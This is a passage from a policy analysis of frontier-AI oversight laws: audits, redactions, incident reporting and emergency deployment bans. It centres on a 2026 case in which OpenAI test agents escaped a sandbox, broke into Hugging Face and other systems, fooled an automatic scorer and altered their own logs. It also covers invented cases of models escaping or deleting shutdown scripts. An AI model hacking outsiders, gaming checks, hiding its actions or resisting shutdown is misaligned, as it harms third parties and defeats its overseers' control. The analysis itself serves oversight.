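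A second review published the same day shows what access to unredacted documents can reveal. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the public version of the August report described the speed-up as "not yet by a factor of 2", while the private version called it plausible that the factor exceeded 2. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the private figures. The public version would have left readers more certain than the company was that the factor was below 2, though the difference between 1.97 and 2 is trivial.

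The public also learned about training runs from METR's work. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three unreleased models from the assessment, whose training finished between July and October. No US law required Anthropic to announce those runs. But METR worked from data Anthropic had selected, so it could easily have missed a run the company wanted to hide.

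Anthropic went further in October, when it gave six METR employees office space, company hardware and roughly the same access as its own risk teams, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. The company cannot veto their findings, and METR may publicly dispute redactions. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture. Without the architecture, METR may not know how many parameters a model has, which it would need to check a compute total. Anthropic also chose its evaluator and could presumably end the arrangement. Under the FRONTIER Act, a very large developer could replace its verifier but would still be required to have one.

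### The White House Accord

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have promised that by 31 December 2026 each will have its own model-safety team and an outside auditor, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The companies had signed an accord with President Trump in September, and they met officials on 3 December to set dates. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. The companies also "aim" to have an independent committee of the board review compliance by then.

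Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes the news site Semafor calling the accord "nonbinding". Trump called it morally binding and stressed self-regulation, according to iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026), a Czech news report. No statute backs the deadline, so a company that misses it pays no fine, and the accord gives the auditor no legal right to see anything. The company's own board conducts the first formal review of compliance. If a company publicly claimed to have an auditor when it had none, the Federal Trade Commission might bring a deception case, but only over the false claim.

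The accord could still be useful if it creates a market for auditors before a law requires them. That will depend on the contracts the companies sign this month, above all on whether auditors can publish without permission.

### What developers may withhold

Even a well-designed law has to let developers withhold some information from the public. The FRONTIER Act would allow redactions to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety, national security and the developer's "risk-prevention mechanisms". The developer would have to describe and justify each redaction, keep the original for five years and send the Under Secretary an unredacted copy. SB 53 allows redactions on similar grounds and also requires developers to keep the original for five years, but it does not require them to send the state an unredacted copy.

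Under the federal rule, the government would have read the details of Anthropic's research speed-up, but Anthropic could still have kept them from the public, because information that would help competitors is a typical trade secret.

Companies will be tempted to redact embarrassing material as well as dangerous material. The bill permits redactions to a verifier's report only as far as reasonably necessary, and federal and state attorneys general may ask the Under Secretary to review a redaction within 30 days. The bill has no such procedure for frameworks, transparency reports or yearly audits, and should add one. Regulations could also copy METR's practice and require each redaction notice to state what kind of evidence is missing and whether the conclusions depend on it.

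The bill's confidentiality rules also need redrafting. One clause would give officials only a redacted copy of the yearly audit, even on request, but another requires the developer to send them an unredacted copy of anything it redacts for publication. The bill exempts verifiers' reports from freedom-of-information requests but not incident reports. Agencies could often refuse requests for incident reports under the general exemption for confidential business information, but a developer deciding how much to write in them would prefer a clear rule.

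A statute should list in advance what officials may publish, which would also help protect the government from compensation claims. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that the government may owe compensation if it discloses a trade secret it had promised to protect, but not if the company submitted the data knowing that the law allowed disclosure.

### The free-speech objection

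Developers may also argue that the Constitution lets them refuse to disclose. The First Amendment limits the government's power to compel speech as well as to suppress it, and it protects companies. In December 2025 xAI sued California over a law requiring developers to publish summaries of their training data, arguing that the law compelled speech and took its trade secrets.

Courts are lenient when the government requires a company to disclose plain facts about its own product or service. *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985) concerned a lawyer who advertised that clients who lost would owe no fees. The Supreme Court let Ohio require him to add that they might owe court costs. Under the test from that case, a requirement to disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial" information must reasonably serve the government's purpose without being unduly burdensome. The government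 usually needs a far stronger justification to require other disclosures. In *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018), the Court ruled against a California law that made pregnancy centres post notices about state-funded abortions, but said it was not questioning long-accepted health and safety warnings.

Two 2024 decisions by the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, pose the most difficulty for AI disclosure laws. In *X Corp. v. Bonta*, the court ruled against requiring social media companies to report how they defined and moderated categories such as hate speech. In *NetChoice v. Bonta*, it ruled against requiring businesses to assess whether their online services might expose children to harmful material and to give the state those assessments on request. California was going to keep the assessments confidential, but the court did not accept that this exempted the requirement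 from the First Amendment. A developer could argue that a requirement to assess catastrophic risk is just as objectionable, because the developer must form and state an opinion on the disputed question of whether its product might kill more than 50 people.

Defenders of disclosure can reply that both cases were about which speech is harmful, while a report that a model used a stolen password describes what a product did, like a car maker's report of faulty brakes. They can also cite *Full Value Advisors v. SEC* (2011), in which the appeals court in Washington, D.C. upheld a rule requiring investment managers to report their holdings to the regulator. The court gave weight to the regulator being the only audience.

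The reply is convincing for dates, compute, test scores, permissions and incidents. It is weaker for published opinions about how dangerous a model is, because experts disagree about that. The FRONTIER Act creates another problem by requiring a very large developer to post the verifier's criticism on its own website. The Under Secretary could publish the redacted report instead, which would inform the public equally well without making the developer publish someone else's views. Lawmakers could also limit public reports to facts and test results, and collect contested forecasts confidentially.

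H.R. 9925 has no clause about what happens if a court strikes down part of it, and courts usually leave the rest of a statute standing. A successful challenge could therefore remove the federal disclosure duties but leave in place the clause that preempts state ones. The same ruling would threaten similar state laws, but a state might be able to write a narrower law that survived, if it weren't preempted. Congress could keep that option open by adding one sentence that ends preemption in any area where a court has blocked the federal duty.

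## What counts as a loss-of-control incident, and did the 2026 case meet the legal definitions?

Besides routine reports, developers must report certain events soon after they happen, and each law defines those events differently. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. Nobody had told the agents to do this. Four weeks later, a California official told legislators that the state's law had not required OpenAI to report the break-in.

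### Who knew what, and when

OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of GPT-5.6 Sol, which it now sells, and of a research model it did not intend to release. It had turned off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability, and it had tried to cut the test environment off from the internet. Most of these dates come from OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | Event |
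|---|---|
| About 26 May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using an unapproved message channel and reaching the internet |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert about the hacking test; on-call staff advise that the test need not stop |
| 5 July | After another alert, staff find that agents have taken control of an internal system, and take it offline |
| 7 July | Hacking tests resume |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again |
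| 11–13 July | Agents break into parts of Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the break-in, without knowing whose agents did it |
| 17 July | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to ask about its own data |
| 19–20 July | A further alert leads OpenAI to connect its agents with the break-in, and it tells Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI tells the public |

OpenAI learned of the break-in a week after it ended. *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) reports that by then Hugging Face had stopped the intrusion itself and told the police. OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have led it to respond sooner. On 5 July, the leaders responsible for incident response did not yet realise that agents were messaging one another, or why that mattered. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the agents also got into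 the systems of a customer of the cloud company Modal Labs and into an account at another service.

Hugging Face published a 23-page account in late July, and OpenAI's staff gave a public talk on 5 August. On 26 August, OpenAI released its technical report, and METR and the safety research organisation Redwood Research released a 91-page study of the agents' behaviour. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) summarises the findings: about 1,200 agents exchanged 70,000 messages, and 700 of them took part in the attack.

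METR and Redwood also found that the agents could already produce answers and were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. This corrected OpenAI's July statement that the agents were looking for the answers to the test. The agents had also tampered with the records of their own actions.

ABC News' *A timeline of developments in AI safety* (2026) lists similar events that other companies soon disclosed. Anthropic said its models had hacked into three organisations during tests. Meta said a "misconfiguration" had let one of its models reach the internet, where it hacked another company. Google confirmed three hacks from May, but only after *The Wall Street Journal* asked. Australia's prime minister revealed that an OpenAI agent had entered a public health-statistics portal on 18 June, and complained that the company took too long to disclose it.

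### Was it a loss of control?

Booth reports that observers called the break-in the first real case of a loss-of-control scenario. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, rejected the term. Common Dreams' *Calls for Guardrails Grow as OpenAI Discloses 'Unprecedented' Autonomous Cyber Attack* quotes her as attributing the break-in to faulty reward functions "on a task it was directed and given access to do".

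Khlaaf has a point about the cause, since the agents were trying to score well on a test and OpenAI found that they behaved worst when a task was close to impossible. But whatever the cause, OpenAI could not direct or stop an attack it did not know about. The company regained control with limited damage, so this was a "deviation", the mildest of the three degrees in *The Loss of Control Playbook*. A reporting law is safer if it relies on a model's actions rather than its goals, because a company can dispute the goals for months.

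### California and New York

SB 53 lists four kinds of critical safety incident. Three require actual harm, including "loss of control of a frontier model causing death or bodily injury". The California Assembly analysis shows that legislators narrowed some categories during drafting to incidents that "actually result in harm". Nobody was hurt at Hugging Face, and the damage was far below the $1 billion threshold in the definition of catastrophic risk.

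Under the remaining definition, which covers deception, a developer must report a model that "uses deceptive techniques against the frontier developer to subvert the controls or monitoring", but only if this happens outside an evaluation designed to elicit such behaviour and "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk". In July, *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) found it uncertain whether each of these conditions was met, partly because the public did not yet know whether the agents had tried to hide anything.

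The August study largely answers that question, since agents that alter their own records to fool a scorer are deceiving the developer who relies on it. OpenAI might reply that a scorer is neither a control nor monitoring, but that argument seems weak because the agents also changed the logs. The exclusion for evaluations probably does not help OpenAI either. It covers only tests designed to bring out deception, and this one measured hacking, although KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reported that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running.

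Catastrophic risk is the hardest condition to meet. Arnold and Llerena considered the incident far short of mass injury or a billion dollars of damage. OpenAI could add that, in a later test, its models were over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure when they ran with ChatGPT's usual instructions and software. But the research model was never going to run inside ChatGPT, and hundreds of agents coordinated an attack on a working company for days without their developer noticing. The August evidence supports at least a reasonable case for a duty to report.

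California disagreed, though it decided before that evidence came out. Jonathan Snow of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the hack "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local. The state's attorney general has since announced an investigation. Even if a report had been compulsory, the public would have learned little from it, because the California Legislature exempted incident reports from the public records law. Arnold and Llerena add that the state laws require little more than a date and a brief summary.

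New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 define critical safety incidents in the same words, so the same argument could arise there once they take effect. No federal law filled the gap in July. According to a Reuters explainer carried by CNA, listed companies must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of finding it material to investors, and state laws require notice when certain personal data leak. Neither requirement covers alarming behaviour as such.

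### The European rules

Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires developers of the largest models to report "serious incidents" to the AI Office "without undue delay". The act defines these as incidents that result in death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental-rights law, or serious harm to property or the environment. Under the Code of Practice, which OpenAI has signed, the deadlines are five days for cybersecurity breaches and 15 days for serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment, according to TNW's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*.

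OpenAI told the EU authorities about the Hugging Face incident, but it is less clear that it had to. The AI Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, except for testing in real-world conditions. MLex (2026) reports doubt about how this applies when a model escapes a supposedly contained test and affects real systems. An escaped model is operating in the real world, but nobody chose to test it there. CEP's *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* identifies another obstacle to a reporting duty, since Article 55 itself concerns models on the market.

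Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, conclude that this incident was reportable but that future ones may not be. A developer would have the strongest case for not reporting if only an unreleased research model had escaped. Official guidance does not settle this, because the Commission's draft guidelines on serious incidents cover high-risk AI systems and, as Freshfields notes, leave out the separate reporting duty for general-purpose models.

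### The three bills in Congress

The FRONTIER Act would have covered the case most simply. The U.S. House text lists "loss of control of such model" as a critical safety incident and requires no injury or damage. A developer would have 72 hours to report an incident after learning enough to reasonably believe that it had occurred. If the incident posed an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer would have to tell a law enforcement agency within 24 hours. But the bill doesn't define loss of control, so a company that shared Khlaaf's view could argue that it had nothing to report.

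The U.S. House text of the AI Kill Switch Act uses a longer definition. A "covered incident" includes a model sabotaging a shutdown instruction, hiding its actions from monitoring, or pursuing a goal its developer did not intend. It also includes unintended conduct that causes at least ten deaths or $100 million in economic damage. But an incident counts only if it happens "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing", and the Hugging Face attack began in a structured test.

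The bill defines red-teaming as testing "in a controlled environment", so a lawyer could argue that the exception ended when the agents got out and the environment was no longer controlled. But the exception might still apply, because the bill doesn't define "other structured testing" and OpenAI's test was still running. The printed text is dated 13 July, eight days before OpenAI's admission, so its drafters could not have planned for this case. Congress could fix the problem by ending the exception as soon as a model affects anything outside the test. The definition matters more in this bill than in the others because a covered incident would also let the government order a shutdown.

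Rep. Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, proposed the broadest reporting duty. His bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), would cover behaviour showing that a model is "attempting to evade human oversight", mislead the people who test or run it, get round its safeguards, avoid shutdown or gain unauthorised access. The Commerce Secretary would decide which models and developers it applies to. Developers would have seven days to report and could face a penalty of up to $2 million for each day they failed to do so. Like the other two bills, it lapses in January.

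Moran's bill also has a narrow exception for tests. The behaviour must come solely from an evaluation designed to elicit it, the model must not be in production use, and the behaviour must not indicate how the model would act in deployment. The exception would not apply because OpenAI designed its test to elicit hacking inside a sandbox, not an attack on a third party's servers.

| Rule and status | Key test | Hugging Face case | Deadline | Due date, counting from 20 July |
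|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (in force) | Death or injury, or deception that shows greater catastrophic risk | California said no; arguable since August | 15 days | 4 August |
| RAISE Act (from 1 January 2027) | Same | Same | 72 hours | 23 July |
| EU AI Act and code (in force) | Serious harm | OpenAI reported; duty disputed for unreleased models | "Without undue delay"; code: five days for cybersecurity breaches | 25 July |
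| FRONTIER Act (pending) | Loss of control, no harm needed | Yes, unless the company disputes the term | 72 hours | 23 July |
| AI Kill Switch Act (pending) | Unintended goals, concealment or sabotage, outside structured testing | Unclear | 15 days | 4 August |
| AI Incident Reporting Act (pending) | Attempts to evade oversight or safeguards | Yes | Seven days | 27 July |

OpenAI disclosed the incident publicly on 21 July, before every date in the last column. These rules would have made a bigger difference if the reporting deadlines had run from the earlier warnings. By 27 June, OpenAI's responders knew that agents in the test were using an improvised message channel to move through the network. Moran's bill would probably have required a report of that by 4 July, a week before the break-in. Under the FRONTIER Act, the discovery of 5 July could have required a report by 8 July, the day the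 agents got back onto the internet. Nobody can say whether officials would have understood such a report or acted on it in time.

### Three harder cases

The Hugging Face attack had a victim. Some invented cases without one show more clearly where the definitions differ.

In the first case, a model gets out of its sandbox during a hacking test, reads public web pages for an hour and changes nothing before staff stop it. In the second, a developer tests whether a model will resist shutdown, and the model deletes the shutdown script. In the third, an engineer mistakenly connects a sandbox to the internet. The model downloads a file through that connection, and the monitoring system reports an escape.

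| Rule | Escape without damage | Resisting shutdown in a test for it | Engineer's mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 and RAISE Act | No | No | No |
| EU AI Act | Probably not | No | No |
| FRONTIER Act | Probably | No | Only if staff still reasonably believe it was an escape when the report is due |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Unclear | No | No |
| AI Incident Reporting Act | Yes | Depends on the model's use | No, once staff know the cause |

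An escape without damage is the most important of these to report, because it shows that containment has failed while there is still time to repair it. Current laws mostly don't cover it. For example, TNW reports that OpenAI's agents exchanged messages on a dormant German wiki for two months, writing roughly 18,000 posts. Outside researchers found the activity. OpenAI filed a report with the Commission, but nobody had shown any measurable harm, and TNW concludes that such harmless misbehaviour has no obvious reporting deadline.

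The shutdown test should usually stay out of incident reports, because a developer that deliberately looks for bad behaviour is doing what the public wants. Moran's bill makes an exception if the model is already in production use, or if the result suggests that it would act the same way in deployment. The first exception is reasonable, but the second requires the developer to make a difficult prediction within a week.

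The engineer's mistake gave the model an internet connection, which it used without attacking anyone. The FRONTIER Act would let a developer report the supposed escape and amend the report once it found the cause. If the model had then broken into another company's systems, as Meta's did, the mistake would explain how it reached the internet but not what it did there. A definition should therefore cover unauthorised access to other people's systems, whether or not an employee's mistake made it possible.

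### GovAI's proposals, tested against aviation

On 18 September, the research organisation GovAI published *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, in which Zaheed Kara makes seven recommendations. The paper begins by noting that the public had learned of the recent incidents only from independent researchers, government evaluators and the companies involved, although several jurisdictions already required incident reports. The aviation sector has tried versions of most of the recommendations.

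**Near misses.** GovAI proposes making developers report events that could have caused serious harm but did not. In 1974, a United Airlines crew approaching Washington misunderstood an instruction and narrowly missed the ground. United warned its own pilots, but no system existed to warn pilots at other airlines. Six weeks later, in December, another airline's crew made the same mistake on the same approach and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people aboard. The US responded by creating the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA has run since 1976.

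*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), which draws on nine safety-critical industries, likewise counts near misses as incidents. Moran's bill has a near-miss clause, but it covers only cases where serious harm was reasonably likely and luck or an outsider prevented it. If the developer's last working safeguard stopped the model after four others had failed, the clause would not apply. Officials would want to know about the four failures, so a better clause would cover any event in which a model got past a safeguard the developer relied on.

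The July case supports GovAI's recommendation to include incidents during training, testing and internal use. *A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (2025) suggested a compulsory system for incidents after deployment, which would have missed the research model that drove the attack. The EU could close its own gap by stating that the exemption for testing ends when a model leaves the test environment.

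GovAI wants outsiders to investigate sufficiently serious incidents and near misses. METR and Redwood showed the value of this when their findings changed both the explanation of the attack and the legal argument about deception. But OpenAI set the terms of their investigation. Mission Local reports that they could examine only the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, and agreed not to assess OpenAI's safeguards or its response. That excluded the warnings in May and why staff let the test continue.

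The US National Transportation Safety Board works differently. Congress requires it to investigate every civil aviation accident in the country, but the board decides how far each inquiry goes. It can subpoena records, and it publishes its findings. Airlines and manufacturers help to establish the facts but do not write the analysis. The board cannot fine anyone or ground an aircraft, which makes it easier for companies to cooperate and for the board to criticise the regulator as well.

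The Cyber Safety Review Board served a similar purpose for hacking until the administration dismissed its members in 2025. It could be blunt, concluding in 2024 that a Chinese intrusion into Microsoft's email service had been preventable. An AI investigation board would need a basis in statute and subpoena power, both of which the cyber board lacked. Its members would also need protection from removal at will by the president, though the courts may limit that protection. The board would need people who can read thousands of agent transcripts, most of whom now work for developers or for groups such as METR.

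**Attribution and records.** Every aircraft has a registration number, and most broadcast their identity. GovAI wants agents to be easier to trace too. When Hugging Face announced its break-in, it didn't know whose agents were responsible. The answer came four days later, when it compared findings with the agents' developer. An identifier in each agent's traffic would help victims reach the developer, but an agent hiding its tracks might remove it, so developers would also need private records of which agents ran where.

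GovAI also recommends that the law specify what data developers must keep. Airlines must preserve wreckage and flight recordings for investigators. Flight recorders can survive a crash, but AI logs also need protection from the model, because the agents in July tampered with theirs. A rule should require developers to store a copy of the logs, including the model's visible reasoning, that no agent can change. METR and Redwood could study the agents' motives only because OpenAI had kept about 1,300 transcripts with that reasoning and handed them over.

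**Safe harbours.** Companies may hide incidents for fear of lawsuits or fines, so GovAI suggests trying out legal protection for early and candid reports. IAPS's *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* made a similar proposal. Aviation already has a narrow protection of this kind. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation to NASA within ten days usually avoids a fine or suspension, but accidents and crimes do not qualify.

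Moran's bill goes much further. Courts could not admit a developer's report as evidence against it, and no government could use the information to regulate the developer or bring an enforcement action, except to enforce the reporting duty. Officials could still use the information to respond to a danger to national security or public safety. Victims could sue with evidence from other sources, but Hugging Face might struggle to find such evidence about warnings inside OpenAI.

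This protection is too broad, because it would cover a company that ignored three alerts as fully as one that had bad luck. A better version would follow aviation practice and protect prompt reports of unintentional near misses, but not reports of incidents that harmed outsiders or that the company tried to conceal. The European approach has no drawbacks and could be adopted first. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the Commission states that reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing.

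**Repairs and shared lessons.** GovAI would require developers to plan repairs, have someone check that they made them, and share the lessons with the rest of the industry. The hacks by Anthropic's, Meta's and Google's models all happened in tests run by the same contractor, Irregular, which said that Meta's case involved a problem Anthropic had disclosed a week earlier. A prompt warning from whichever company noticed first might have prevented the other hacks, as United's warning might have saved the airliner in 1974.

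Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI already have a voluntary agreement to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities, but the Future of Life Institute (2025) found the details of its use unclear. The FRONTIER Act would add only an annual report to Congress, starting in 2028, with anonymised, aggregated information about incidents. An annual report is far too slow for a fault in a shared testing environment. The regulator should be able to send developers a technical warning within days, without naming the company that reported the problem.

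### Too many reports, or too little looking?

Broad definitions could bury officials in trivial reports. Moran's bill is vulnerable to this because models often try to get around restrictions. Suppose a developer runs a million training attempts a day and the model tries to evade a safeguard in one of every thousand. The developer would have to report 1,000 events a day, each with a detailed description. The bill would also require reports of capabilities that could seriously assist hacking or weapons development, so a developer might have to report a strong model even if it had done nothing wrong. The FRONTIER Act has fewer triggers, but the Under Secretary would have to review every developer's report with no dedicated budget.

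California avoided this by narrowing the definition to death and injury, but that leaves the state with reports of events it would have heard about anyway. It is better to treat serious and minor events differently. After the July attack, METR urged companies to log all such incidents and investigate the most serious ones in depth, according to The Decoder. Arnold and Llerena would accept periodic, aggregated reports for many events and, where speed matters, a short notice followed by details.

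A law could require developers to send a notice within 72 hours if a model reaches a system it had no permission to use, hides or alters records, or resists shutdown outside a test designed for that. Developers would report blocked attempts and ordinary cheating as totals in their regular training reports. Under this rule, OpenAI would have owed notices for the events of late May, 27 June and 5 July, before the attack on Hugging Face. The industry might file dozens or perhaps a few hundred notices a year. NASA's aviation reporting system handles more than 100,000 reports a year, though it has had fifty years to develop.

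The other worry is that companies will stop looking for incidents. Most deadlines start when a developer learns of an incident or has good reason to believe one has occurred, so a company with poor monitoring has fewer incidents to report. This is a serious weakness in every law and bill described here, and a broader definition makes it worse by adding to what a careful company must disclose.

But the problem is worse under voluntary reporting because, as Arnold and Llerena point out, companies that volunteer information attract more scrutiny than those that stay silent. A reporting duty at least applies to both. To keep companies looking for incidents, the law should set a minimum standard of monitoring and treat what on-call staff know as known to the company. It should also let outsiders report incidents, as the FRONTIER Act would. If an outsider finds an incident before the developer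 does, the regulator should ask about the developer's monitoring as well as the incident.

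## How would a deployment ban after an incident work?

In the United States, a developer that reports a serious incident normally decides for itself whether the model stays in use. Two pending bills would let a federal official overrule the developer. The FRONTIER Act would give this power to the Secretary of Commerce, and the AI Kill Switch Act would give it to the Secretary of Homeland Security. The EU already has a similar power. In June 2026, the US government used export controls, rather than an AI statute, to make Anthropic withdraw two models.

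A deployment ban makes it illegal to offer a model to users. It is one of the harsher measures a government could order, and many incidents call for a milder one.

### From a speed limit to a shutdown

*Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) sets out what a company can do when a model it has released turns out to be dangerous. It sorts the measures into five groups: restrictions on users, limits on how often people can use the model, restrictions on its capabilities, restrictions on its uses, and shutdown. The paper deals with models already available to customers, so it does not include suspending internal use. The table below adds that option and lists the measures roughly from mild to severe.

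| Measure | Example | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Limit users or speed | Block suspicious accounts, or cap the number of prompts per hour | Blocked users can open new accounts |
| Disable a capability | Stop the model from browsing the web or setting its own sub-goals | Customers lose a feature they may rely on |
| Return to an older model | Send all requests to the previous version | The older version may have the same fault |
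| Suspend release | Close the model to customers while staff keep using it | Does nothing about risks inside the company |
| Suspend internal use | Stop staff and their AI agents from using the model | Also stops the research that might find the fault |
| Full shutdown | Stop every copy and, at the extreme, delete the weights | Deletion destroys evidence |

Limiting how much customers can use a model is sometimes enough. In one of the paper's invented scenarios, a company raises the number of prompts that customers can send per hour, which makes AI agents built on its model practical for the first time. Journalists then discover that some of these agents are running a campaign to destabilise a small country's government. The company restores the old limit for everyone except approved customers such as emergency services, and lifts the limit a few months later. A rate limit works here because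 the harm depends on volume. It would be useless against a model that gives out instructions for a biological weapon, since one answer is enough to do harm.

A model becomes harder to shut down as more people depend on it. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours and Meta its science model Galactica after three days, before many customers had built anything on them. O'Brien and colleagues warn that sudden withdrawal could cause deaths in some industries. They want developers and safety-critical customers to agree on a fallback in advance, such as an older model, ordinary software or human operators.

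Exempting hospitals and utilities from a shutdown isn't always safe. In another of the paper's scenarios, attackers get past a model's filters faster than its developer can repair them. The developer considers keeping the model open to approved customers, then closes it to everyone because the attackers could break into the approved accounts. A fallback is also of little use if staff haven't practised it. A hospital that has cut its clerical staff can't replace a model within an hour. Regulators should therefore require hospitals and utilities that rely on a frontier model to rehearse working without it, as hospitals already do for power cuts.

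### An emergency order under the FRONTIER Act

Section 8 of the FRONTIER Act, the more detailed of the two American procedures, would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict the development, deployment or internal use of a frontier model after finding that it presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". Because the finding is about future risk, an incident could be evidence for an order, but it would not be required or be enough on its own.

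The Secretary could suspend a model only if it posed a catastrophic risk, which means a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. A faulty model that had caused an accident killing 20 people would not meet that threshold if the worst it could do again was about the same. The Secretary could, however, suspend a model that kept breaking into the control systems of power stations, even if it had hurt nobody.

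The word "imminent" may not narrow the power much. The U.S. House of Representatives text defines the term as a "present or impending catastrophic risk", and a catastrophic risk only has to be foreseeable and material. On a literal reading, the risk must exist now, but the disaster could be years away. A court might require more urgency, since Congress would be calling these emergency orders. The bill should specify which reading applies, because the literal one would let the Secretary suspend almost any model with strong hacking capabilities and weak safeguards.

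A developer's independent verifier could start a case with a referral, which it has 72 hours to make after concluding that a model poses such a risk. The Secretary could also act without a referral, for example after reading an incident report.

The next step is a provisional order, which requires only a preliminary determination. The Secretary must normally first give the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem and be heard, but the bill does not set the length of this period. If the danger is too imminent to allow delay, the Secretary can serve the order immediately with a written explanation, and promptly afterwards offer the developer a chance to fix the problem.

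The order takes effect when the developer receives it. It must name the model, describe the dangerous activity, list the restrictions, set a timetable for compliance and state what would end the order. The restrictions can be narrow. For example, the Secretary could close a model to the public but not to hospitals, or allow internal use only on computers with no internet connection. The section doesn't require the Secretary to consider who depends on the model, and Congress should add that requirement.

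| Days after the developer receives the order | What happens |
|---|---|
| 3 | Deadline for sending Congress the order and the reasons for it |
| 10 | Last day for the developer to ask for a hearing |
| 40 | Last day for the Secretary to rule, if the developer asked on day 10 |
| 45 | The provisional order lapses unless a final order has replaced it |
| 134 | A final order issued on day 44 lapses unless the Secretary renews it |

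At the hearing, the developer sees the information behind the order, and the Secretary has to show that "adequate evidence" supports it. The Secretary also appoints the hearing officer. If the ruling is late, the Secretary cannot issue a final order, and the provisional order expires on day 45. If the ruling comes early, the provisional order expires seven days after it. The Secretary cannot then issue a new provisional order on the same facts.

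A final order requires a full written finding. If the department has published methods for judging such risks, it must apply them in a technical assessment. That requirement gives officials a reason never to publish any methods, so the bill should set a deadline for publishing them. A final order lasts 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it any number of times, with a new finding each time. The Secretary must lift an order once the developer has met its conditions or the risk has passed, and must answer a developer's request to lift it within 14 days.

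The developer can challenge a final order in the federal district court in Washington, D.C., which can overturn it if it is arbitrary or unlawful. The order stays in force during the case unless the court decides otherwise. Violations cost up to $10 million a day. That might not deter a company with $10 billion in annual revenue if the suspended model earned half of it, or about $14 million a day. The bill therefore also allows court injunctions and, for wilful violations, up to ten years in prison.

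An order would automatically cover versions of the suspended model that the developer fine-tunes, compresses or merges with another model. But it would not cover a small model trained on the suspended model's outputs before the developer received the order, unless the Secretary named that model.

The bill's greatest weakness is that no court can review a provisional order until a final order exists. A Secretary who wanted to punish a company could suspend its best model for up to 45 days, let the order lapse, and never have to defend it in court. A new model can fall behind within months, so a 45-day suspension is a severe penalty. The bill allows immediate constitutional challenges to the section itself or to the Secretary's authority. It is less clear that a company could bring one against a particular order, for example by arguing that the order was retaliation for criticising the president.

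The department has to publish final orders but not provisional ones. Congress could reduce the danger by requiring the department to publish provisional orders within days, and by letting a judge decide within a week whether each one has a plausible basis. Dangerous models could stay suspended during that week.

The essay *congress moves at tech pace the frontier act* makes the opposite complaint, that the power is too narrow. It argues that the bill lets officials see a lot but act only on large events. If a developer reported five escapes from its sandboxes in a year, none close to catastrophic, the Secretary could not order it to improve the sandboxes. Trahan's planned rewrite might fill this gap. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Who Determines the Rules, Who Pays for the Infrastructure?* (2026), it would let officials order developers to correct inadequate safeguards. Such an order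 would probably be useful far more often than a suspension.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

Rep. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Rep. Nathaniel Moran introduced this bill as H.R. 9917 on 23 July 2026, the same day as the FRONTIER Act. H.R. 9917 is in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu, whom House Democrats elected caucus chair in November, wants Congress to pass it before the session ends, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill Into House Democratic* (2026).

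The Secretary of Homeland Security can use the bill's emergency power only after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence and determining that a covered incident "has occurred". A model hiding its actions from monitoring can count as a covered incident even if it causes no harm. But if the evidence shows only that a model is likely to cause a disaster next week, the Secretary cannot use the power until an incident occurs.

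The Secretary could then order any action proportionate to the incident, from suspending a few accounts to shutting the system down. The company would have to preserve the model's weights and records, warn users as far as practicable, and confirm that it had complied. Officials would check its compliance by audit or on-site inspection. Preserving the weights makes sense because investigators may need to rerun the model to learn what went wrong.

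The company gets no hearing before the order. It has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, and the order stays in force meanwhile. The Secretary has five days to answer, and silence counts as a refusal. American aviation law sets the same two time limits when the Federal Aviation Administration suspends a pilot's or airline's certificate in an emergency, but those appeals go to a separate body, the National Transportation Safety Board. Congress could also send appeals of deployment bans to a separate body.

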